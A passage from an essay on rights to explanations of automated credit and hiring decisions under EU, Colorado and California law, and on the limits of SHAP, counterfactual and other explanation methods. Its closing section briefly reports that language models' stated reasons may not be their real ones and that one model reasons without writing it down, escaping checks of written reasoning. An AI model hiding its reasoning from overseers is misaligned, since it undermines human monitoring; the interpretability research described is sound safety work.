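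*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what a person must be told when she asks for an explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information about the logic behind the check, and the Court had to consider whether it had done so.

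According to the Court, the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use either one. The judges suggested that it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For instance, the lender might tell its applicant that she would have scored 60 if her debts had been $6,000 lower.

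The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. A national law can't settle the question in advance by excluding trade secrets altogether. This is much stronger than Colorado's law, which lets the deployer decide for itself that something is a trade secret, as long as it notifies the person that it has withheld information.

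### Article 86 of the AI Act, phrase by phrase

The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* is a single long sentence followed by two exceptions, and most of its phrases affect who can use it:

- "Taken by the deployer on the basis of the output". The applicant asks the lender, not the software company. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so a refusal by the loan officer at a score of 55 is within the right if the score was a basis for it.
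- "A high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 86 leaves out point 2 of that list, on critical infrastructure. Systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, are not in Annex III.
- "Legal effects or similarly significantly affects that person". This echoes the GDPR, and a refused loan would normally qualify.
- "In a way that they consider to have an adverse impact". The person's own view counts, so she doesn't have to prove harm before she gets an explanation. The impact must be on her health, safety or fundamental rights. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so an applicant who suspects racial bias has a good claim.
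- "Clear and meaningful explanations". The Act doesn't define these words. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the obvious place for a court to look for a standard.
- "The role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The lender would have to describe the score, the cut-offs and what the loan officer did.
- "The main elements of the decision taken". This is vaguer than "principal reasons". On a generous reading, the elements include the debts and missed payments that lowered the score. On a narrow one, the lender could stop at the fact that the score was 55 and the officer saw no reason to override it.

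Under the narrow reading, the applicant would receive something close to the letter that is inadequate under United States law. The word "meaningful" is evidence against that reading, but the Article refers to the AI system's role and does not mention its logic, which supports the narrow reading.

Article 86(2) allows for exceptions in EU or national law. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. If a refusal was wholly automated, the lender could argue that the GDPR already does. For car loans and other consumer credit, it could also cite the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. That directive lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing. Article 86 therefore probably matters most outside lending, such as when a recruiter rejects a job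 application after seeing a low ranking.

It is debatable whether the right in Article 86 already applies. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 is described as covering Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and the Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 does not mark it as amended.

On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation without relying on Chapter III, and the legislature could have expressly postponed the Article.

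The opposing reading relies on the term "high-risk AI system". Article 6, which is in Chapter III, makes an Annex III system high-risk. If Article 6 doesn't apply yet, arguably no system is high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 either. There is also a practical argument that the right to an explanation would otherwise apply more than a year before the duties that make it usable. Until December 2027, the developer doesn't have to give the lender the instructions for use that would help it interpret the score, and the lender doesn't have to tell applicants that it uses such a system.

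The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which exists whether or not Article 6 applies. But even if courts accept that reading, many people may not benefit from it for years. The Act's exemption for older systems covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to a model installed before the cut-off date.

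### How Colorado replaced prevention with disclosure

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required deployers to explain their decisions. It would also have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined to include disparate impact. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026, and the law never took effect.

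Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department also filed a complaint. According to KPA, a company that sells workplace compliance services, a federal court temporarily barred enforcement on 27 April 2026. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

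According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the new law left out the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments, mandatory risk-management programmes and some of the detailed disclosures to consumers. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a general shift among states from compulsory bias audits towards transparency, and cites a Connecticut hiring bill as another example.

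The change is large for a lender with an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the 2024 law, knowing about that ratio and doing nothing could have been a violation. Under the 2026 law, the lender complies if it sends the right notices, and it has no duty to calculate the ratio. It could still lose a case under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, which remain in force, but someone would first have to find the disparity. In such a case, the court would hold the developer and the deployer each responsible for its share of the fault, and neither could use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

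The new law requires notice at two points. Before using the system, the deployer must announce that it does so, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the result is an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to send the person:

- a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it;
- a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
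- an explanation of her rights to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision.

The right to reconsideration applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant can correct a payment that the credit bureau wrongly recorded as missed, but she can't demand a correction to her score of 44, although a human reviewer could decide to disregard it.

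Some sectors are mostly exempt from Colorado's law. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law owe patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus fuller disclosures when a system decides on financial assistance. A patient whose sepsis alert failed would not receive an explanation under the Colorado law.

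### Rule 6.4 and the deployer that can't explain

The Colorado Department of Law added the phrase "principal reasons" in Rule 6.4 of its August 2026 draft rules; it does not appear in the statute's list of what the notice must contain. The attorney general revised and renumbered the rules before adopting a final version on 19 November, so the wording that applies in January may differ from the August text.

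The August draft requires the deployer to state the principal reasons "with specificity". As in Regulation B, internal standards or policies are not an acceptable reason, but "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. The draft also goes beyond federal law. If the decision relied on a score or an inference about the person, the deployer must disclose it, along with the data behind any inference. The deployer must also disclose any single fact that triggered an automatic refusal and, if the problem was missing information, list what was missing.

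Under two clauses, a deployer breaches the law if it can't explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons for the decision. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, concluded that under this draft an employer could not use a tool in Colorado if the vendor couldn't supply the reasons for an individual result. This gives buyers a reason to reject opaque products, which could have more effect than the letters.

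Lenders get a partial exemption. Under the draft, a lender that sends the federal notice can simply add the Colorado information about the system, the data and the applicant's rights. The passing letter above would need a few more lines:

> The page below lists the name, version and developer of the automated system we used, and the types and sources of data about you. You can also use the page to ask us to correct inaccurate data or have a member of staff reconsider our decision.

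The draft would not require the lender to describe the score's role in the decision, although the statute seems to require that even of lenders. It also would not require the lender to disclose the score of 44 in the letter, although an employer or landlord would have to disclose its own score.

In one of the department's sample notices, a bank uses an automated system to decide which overdue credit card accounts to send to debt collectors. The bank tells a customer that the principal reason for its decision was an inference about her likelihood of repaying, based on her "geographic location, credit score, and payment history". In a segregated city, location is probably a proxy for race, so the customer or her lawyer might well start asking questions. But the letter doesn't show how much location counted, or whether the bank sends more accounts to collectors from black neighbourhoods than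 from white ones with similar payment records. The department says its examples don't imply that the factors in them are lawful.

The draft allows but does not require deployers to give people some comparative information by telling them how common each output was. For example, a deployer could list the five most frequent scores and the share of people who received each in the past year. The draft does not suggest breaking these figures down by group.

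### The fight over Colorado's rules

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page set out a short timetable, with a draft on 11 August, comments until 26 October, and final rules before 1 January 2027. An interim draft appeared on 6 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups asked the attorney general to reconsider, citing conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare.

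Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, made the most detailed case. The Chamber wanted the duties to begin at least twelve months after publication. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber pointed out that this promise isn't binding. It also objected to naming every source of personal data, including the original source behind a data broker. The statute requires only "types, categories, and sources", and a company that buys data through several intermediaries may not know where the data originated. The Chamber also opposed letting people obtain their final scores on request, arguing that competitors or fraudsters could use scores to work out how a model functions.

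The objection about data sources has some merit, since tracing data back through brokers could cost a lot. But the applicant needs the name of the source to correct an error there. If she is told only "public records", she can't tell which court confused her with someone else. The objection about scores is weaker when a single applicant learns only her own score, though it would be stronger if someone collected thousands of them.

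There was also disagreement about which decisions the law covers. The interim draft presumed that a system had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the system's output and made a decision that agreed with it. Crenshaw said this confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would apply even when a careful reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the system.

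The attorney general doesn't seem to have conceded this point. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. Under that text, a score or ranking is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. The test he quotes doesn't require the decision to agree with the score. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the score also counts as evidence.

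Staney reports that the adopted rules give a deployer 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review, and 45 days to complete the review. AI "may not assist" in the review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted definition of financial services expressly includes servicing and debt collection. The August definition mentioned neither, although the sample notice about overdue credit cards treated collection as covered.

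Consumer groups thought the drafts were too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other organisations called the October version a positive step but objected to provisions they saw as loopholes for deployers. EPIC's lawyer told the public hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed a more specific criticism, which she summarises in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant has nothing to investigate if an employer tells her that it considered "employment information", but if it tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record, question the requirement, or argue that other work should count. By this standard, "credit score and length of employment" is also a poor reason, yet the August draft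 approved it.

The law's practical effect will depend on the attorney general, who alone can enforce it. Until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, though not if the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so few staff, the office will probably have to rely on complaints, and people who receive a plausible explanation have no obvious reason to complain.

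It's also unclear whether the xAI case still prevents enforcement. Staney writes that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. KPA says the April order was directed at the 2024 law, and that the law's repeal has largely overtaken it. KPA's account is more plausible because the April order predates the new bill, unless the court has issued another order since.

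### California's narrower trigger and wider right

California's rules, made under the state's privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's in *A view from DC*, written for IAPP. California's rules cover only businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's have no minimum size and include nonprofits. California's rules also leave out insurance and public benefits.

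The biggest difference is how each state treats human involvement. California's rules apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If the hypothetical lender were an employer ranking job candidates in the same way, both states would cover its automatic rejections of candidates who score below 50. Probably only Colorado would cover the cases from 50 to 59 that a person reviews, because its presumption applies even when a competent reviewer looks at the score.

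Once California's rules apply, they give people more. Before using the system, the business must explain which categories of personal information affect the output, how it uses the output, and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask for the specific output about her, the parameters that produced it, and how the business used it. Because she has to request this information, the rule is closer to the GDPR than to Regulation B. The business must also either let her opt out of the automated process or let her appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for some hiring and admissions tools that assess only a person's ability to perform and do not unlawfully discriminate.

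An actual lender may not have to meet most of these requirements. California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what people put in a loan application. The applicant would still get reasons mainly through Regulation B.

### Why institutions might owe people reasons

All of these laws assume that a refused person has a claim to reasons even if the refusal was correct. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends that assumption in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Her argument can be set out in four steps:

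1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to act on those interests.
2. They can't do this without explanations. They need to know which facts led to a decision and what is supposed to justify deciding on that basis.
3. Institutions that hold power over people must protect interests as important as this one, unless the cost is too high.
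4. The cost of explaining decisions is generally not too high.

People therefore have a right to an explanation, and an institution wrongs them if it adopts a system too opaque to provide one.

To advocate for herself in Vredenburgh's sense, the applicant needs to know what to change before she applies again, and she needs to be able to spot a mistake or an unfair rule and hold someone responsible. The passing letter meets the first need quite well but the second only partly, because the lender names the missed payments without justifying the weight it gave them or the cut-off of 60. None of the laws above clearly requires that justification, so they all fall short of what Vredenburgh thinks people are owed.

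One objection to the second premise is that self-advocacy may be a poor way to protect people from harms that no individual can see. If the lender refuses creditworthy applicants from one group four times as often as those from another, a truthful letter encourages each applicant it refuses from the first group to blame her own debts. An auditor with access to all the decisions could discover the pattern without explaining any of them, and might protect the applicants much better than they could protect themselves.

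Vredenburgh's argument can still hold, but with a narrower scope. The applicant needs the reasons for her own rejection to learn that paying off a credit card would get her the loan, or to notice that one of the missed payments was her sister's, because an auditor won't do either for her. To discover that the lender treats her group worse, she needs someone who can see how it treats other applicants.

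## How explanations are computed and what they can show in theory

A lender whose model only adds up points can read the principal reasons for a refusal from a table. In most current models the inputs interact, so a low income might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone with a long one. A lender using such a model needs a separate calculation to find the two or three factors to put in its letter. It can use feature attribution, which divides the output for one applicant among her inputs, or look for a counterfactual explanation of the kind the EU's Court of Justice suggested. Either way, the law requires the actual reasons, so the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the output.

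### Dividing a refusal among its inputs

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on his idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players, and the winnings as the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output for a comparison group.

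Imagine revealing the applicant's inputs to the model one at a time and noting how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of each move depends on what the model already knows, so the calculation covers every possible order and averages the moves. For an input i, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and s is the size of that set. The sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the model's average output given only the inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those inputs come before i.

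Suppose a model uses only income and credit history, and gives an applicant a 0.10 chance of approval. To find the model's output when only her income is known, the lender combines her income with the credit history of each person in the comparison group, runs the model on each combination, and averages the outputs.

| What the model knows about her | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
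|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Credit history only | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Attribution to income** | −0.175 | −0.525 |
| **Attribution to credit history** | −0.225 | −0.275 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half. Against all applicants, the sums are:

- income: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.50) + (0.10 − 0.35)] = −0.175
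- credit history: ½ × [(0.35 − 0.50) + (0.10 − 0.40)] = −0.225

The two attributions add up to −0.40, the change from the average of 0.50 to her 0.10. Credit history is the principal reason.

When the applicant is compared with approved applicants, the principal reason is income, by a wide margin, even though her file and the model have not changed. Approved applicants tend to have incomes high enough to make up for a credit history like hers (0.70), but their credit histories do much less to make up for her income (0.45). A letter naming credit history and a letter naming income would both be faithful, because they rest on different comparisons, and US credit rules let the lender choose which comparison to use.

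Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this general type has all three of a set of desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy (the attributions add up to the right total), missingness (an absent input gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that an input contributes more, its attribution doesn't fall). The proof establishes how to divide the total once someone has chosen a comparison group, but not which group to choose.

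The calculation also takes a lot of computation. A model with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 possible sets of known inputs, and each needs its own average. Exact computation is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every model, and most software approximates. One common shortcut treats the inputs as independent of each other. The software may then run the model on impossible cases, such as a 23-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and include the results in the average.

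### What would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions without describing the model's internal logic. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time, and thought people could do all of this without learning how the model works. To find an explanation, software searches for a small change in the applicant's inputs that changes the output while everything else stays the same. The ideal is the "closest possible world" in which she gets the loan.

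There are usually several such worlds. The hypothetical lender's applicant scored 44 and needed 60. Suppose that $6,000 less debt would have added 16 points, a clean payment record 9 points, and an average postcode 7 points. All of these statements would then be true of her refusal:

- With $6,000 less debt, she would have scored 60.
- With no missed payments and $3,000 less debt, she would have scored 61.
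- With no missed payments and a home in an average postcode, she would have scored 60.

Only the last one mentions the input most likely to be a proxy for race. Reducing her debt by $6,000 would have been enough to get her the loan but was not necessary, since she could have gotten it in other ways. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) formally distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and concludes that nearly all existing tools produce one family of sufficient reasons for individual cases.

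Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that many counterfactuals can be true at once, and suggested giving people a varied set. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that someone still has to choose the set, and that the choice rests on assumptions applicants never see.

The software needs a common scale of distance to decide whether $5,000 of income is a smaller change than a year in the same job. It normally takes that scale from the spread of values in the training data, so two lenders with different data could give the same person different advice. Neither scale reflects how hard a change would be for the applicant. One applicant might only have to wait to complete a year in the same job, while another would have to turn down a job with better health insurance.

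Real actions also change more than one input. An applicant who is told she needs a higher income may find a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. The explanation she received didn't mention length of employment. The lender may also have retrained its model by then. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. That would solve the problem of retraining, but it would disadvantage a lender that had good reason to retrain, such as a recession.

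The lender's freedom to choose matters most when its interests differ from the applicant's. Loans come at different interest rates, so a counterfactual has to be based on one of them. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could describe the changes that would qualify an applicant for the rate most profitable to the lender, and she might never learn that she could have gotten a cheaper loan.

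They also see a risk that counterfactual explanations could hide discrimination. Counterfactual methods favour inputs that are easy to change, and nobody can change their race or age. A decision could depend heavily on such a trait while every explanation concerns debts and savings, leaving applicants to believe that the result was under their control. Counterfactuals can be more useful for getting a loan later, but a list of the factors that counted most against an applicant would give her a better chance of noticing grounds for a discrimination claim, even if she could do nothing about those factors.

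### Disagreement between methods

SHAP has many alternatives. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, and gradient methods measure how fast the output changes with small changes in each input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance who used such tools at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another.

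The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One contained 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each. Another contained 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each, and their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, perhaps because there were more inputs to rank. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

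Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it sounds, because two methods can measure different things and both be right, as happened with the two comparison groups above. A gradient method estimates the effect of a tiny change in income, while SHAP measures the applicant's distance from a comparison group. But the results go into the same sentence of the same letter. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues found that 86% of responses described an arbitrary way of settling disagreements, such as picking a favourite method, or no way at all. A lender in that position can't really defend its choice of principal reasons, though it may well have acted in good faith.

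*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This would make a lender's letters more consistent, and the lender could decide how much agreement to aim for. But agreement alone isn't evidence of faithfulness, since several methods can miss the same thing.

### What attributions can't establish

Suppose a model uses only one input, years in the current job. The average chance of approval is 0.50, and an applicant with four years gets 0.70. Because the attributions must add up to the difference between her chance and the average, her four years get +0.20. This attribution is correct, but it doesn't show whether a fifth year would help her. If the model has learned that people who stay for five years or longer are worse risks, her chance might fall to 0.40 at five years.

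*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. Linear means that if the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

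The theorem assumes that the input can vary within some range around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in the relevant ways near the applicant while being piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether raising an input would help or hurt. The theorem shows that no rule for reading attributions can guarantee better success rates than a weighted coin. For example, if a rule is certain to spot at least 90% of the cases where raising the input hurts, whichever of these models the lender uses, it can guarantee being right in no more than 10% of the cases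 where raising the input helps.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval, and tested the attributions on 20 examples per network. On almost every dataset, SHAP was close to random guessing at finding which direction to change an input and which inputs the model responded to. Gradient methods and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but not reliably.

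The theorem does not apply to every lender's model. If a model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. If a lender forces its model to be monotonic, so that a higher income never lowers the score, the flexibility assumption fails. But the applicant then knows which way to move from the constraint alone, without any attribution.

The theorem also does not show that SHAP gives false principal reasons. An attribution measures how much each factor lowered the applicant's score relative to a comparison group, which is close to what the US credit rules describe. But it is unreliable as advice to the applicant, and a regulator cannot rely on a zero attribution for postcode as proof that the model ignores postcode.

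Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simple remedy. Someone with access to the model can change the input, run the model again and see what happens. In one of their calculations, a tester checks whether changing any of ten inputs by 5% changes the output by more than 1%. For models whose output can't jump too sharply, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of such effects with no false alarms. That many runs take very little computing for most credit models, so the developer or a regulator could easily do the test. An applicant who has only a letter could not, because they can't run the model.

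Another theorem concerns inputs that overlap, as income and postcode do in most cities. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) at once. When two inputs carry much of the same information, several equally accurate models exist, and some rely more on one input while others rely more on the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change if retraining produces a different one. An applicant refused in March because of her income could get a letter in September naming her postcode, with no change in her circumstances or in the model's accuracy. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many models, which makes them stable but leaves overlapping inputs unordered. Proxies overlap with other inputs almost by definition, so the rankings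 are least stable for the inputs that matter most in a discrimination case.

### True reasons and a hidden disparity

Suppose a lender has none of these problems. It approves everyone with at least five years of credit history and refuses everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants from each group, 200 in group A and 500 in group B have shorter histories. The approval rates are 80% and 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.63, below the four-fifths threshold.

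The lender sends 700 letters, and each gives "short credit history" as the reason. Every letter is true, because credit history is the only factor in the decision, and any attribution method would identify the same factor. The counterfactual is just as reliable, because each of the 700 people would have got the loan with five years of history. Short credit history is also a proxy for membership of group B, which makes up half of the applicants but 71% of those with short histories, perhaps because many of its members moved to the country recently.

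Nobody could discover the disparity from the letters, even with all 700 of them and a record of each recipient's group. A reader would count 200 letters to group A and 500 to group B, but the lender would have sent the same letters if group A had supplied only 400 applicants, 200 of them with short histories. It would then have approved half of each group, for an impact ratio of 1. An explanation depends on the model and one person's data, while disparate impact also depends on how many people in each group applied and what their data were like. Two lenders can therefore send identical sets of truthful letters and have very different impact ratios.

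If a model doesn't use an applicant's group as an input, changing her group and leaving the rest of her file alone won't change the output. It is accurate to say that the model would have refused her whatever her race, and she may well find that reassuring. But this test doesn't show how past discrimination may have affected the rest of her file. If her group had never been shut out of ordinary banking, her credit history might have been longer.

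The letters also contain nothing to help a court decide whether the lender can justify the disparity. For example, they don't show how well short credit histories predict missed repayments, or whether a record of rent payments would predict them equally well.

Attributions are more useful to an auditor who already has everyone's results by group. Each person's attributions add up to the difference between their output and an average that is the same for everyone, so the auditor can divide the gap between two groups' average outputs exactly among the inputs. In this example, credit history would account for the whole gap of 30 percentage points. With a real model, the auditor might find that postcode accounted for half the gap and ask the lender to justify using it. Overlapping inputs would make the division less certain, but the auditor could still use it as a starting point.

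All this assumes honest explanations, and a company can also make its explanations look fair when its model is not.

### Models that people can read

If explanations of complicated models are this unreliable, lenders could use models that don't need them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She calls a model interpretable if a person can follow how the model itself works, as with a short list of rules or a scorecard.

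Rudin argues that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model and the original would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether hers is one of them. This is a strong objection to methods that imitate the model with a simpler one, as LIME does. It applies less directly to Shapley values, which are computed from the model's own outputs but leave out a great deal.

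Her other main claim is that complicated models are often no more accurate than simple ones, at least where the data are tables of meaningful facts like income and missed payments. Her leading example is COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, she and her colleagues got similar accuracy with a rule that fits in a few lines. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. She argues that such results are to be expected because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Having many equally good models also makes rankings of overlapping inputs unstable.

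Other researchers doubt that the choice is so easy. Lundberg and Lee describe a tension between accuracy and interpretability, because complex models often do best on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues note that deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler models. Both remarks concern machine learning in general, including images and text, where Rudin's claim is weakest. For tabular credit data, the size of the gap is an open question for each lender, and it affects applicants too. If a complex model wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants and an interpretable one refuses 6%, choosing the interpretable model means refusing 100 more of every 10,000 creditworthy applicants.

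There are also practical objections to interpretable models. Finding the best short rule can be very hard computationally, and it takes skilled staff whom a small lender may not have. A developer that sells its model may not want one simple enough for any customer to copy. Barocas and colleagues say businesses like explanations that highlight a few inputs partly because these let them keep their models complex and secret. A scorecard with 60 lines is technically interpretable but still hard for a person to follow.

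Rudin suggests that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require developers to report how well an interpretable model does on the same task. This requirement seems easy to defend, because it would add one line to a model card and replace a general argument about accuracy with a number for the specific task.

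A readable model makes some discrimination obvious. Anyone who reads the Broward County rule can see that it treats young men and young women differently. Disparate impact is less obvious. The number of prior offences on someone's record depends partly on where the police patrol, which the rule doesn't show. The five-year rule for credit history is as interpretable as a model can be, but it still has an impact ratio of 0.63.

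### The comparison with human deciders

A common complaint about these standards is that no loan officer could meet them. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (John Zerilli and colleagues, 2019) develops this complaint, arguing that human decisions are opaque too, since people have little access to the processes that produce their judgments and often give reasons that they put together afterwards. In a study from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them.

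We nevertheless accept ordinary reasons from judges and officials, such as "she had missed two payments", without asking how their brains produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that demanding more from software would be a double standard. They argue that explanations of a model's decisions should be the sort of reasons people give each other, and that insisting on a full account of the model's mechanism could deprive the public of systems that decide better than people do.

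Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that some situations justify asking more of algorithms. Scale is one good reason. A prejudiced loan officer affects the people who come to one desk, and a colleague may have different prejudices or none, whereas a faulty model applies the same fault to every applicant. If several lenders buy the same model, applicants can't escape the fault by switching between them.

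A model is also far easier to test than a person. In an afternoon, a developer can run a credit model on the same application 20,000 times with small changes, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier versions. We accept weak evidence about human reasoning partly because we can't get anything better, but that reason doesn't apply to a credit model. On the other hand, a loan officer, unlike a model, can be questioned under oath and may lose her job for lying.

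The objection does succeed against the view that returning decisions to people would make the stated reasons honest. If loan officers can't reliably report why they refused someone, their denial letters are no better evidence about discrimination than a model's attributions. Discrimination law has dealt with this problem before, in *Griggs*, where the workers won without proving what Duke Power's managers were thinking.

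### Reading the inside of a language model

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, make the problem harder. If an employer asks one to rank 300 CVs, the inputs are the words of each CV, and attribution methods do badly with words. Krishna and colleagues tried their six methods on a program that sorted news articles by topic and was tiny by current standards. Most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top words.

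A language model can also write out its own reasons fluently and at any length, but tests have cast doubt on whether those are its real reasons. Researchers can instead examine the model's internal activity directly, which is called interpretability research. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of one of the leading groups, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts together produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

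The need for such work is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who check only the written reasoning will miss more. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, which Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

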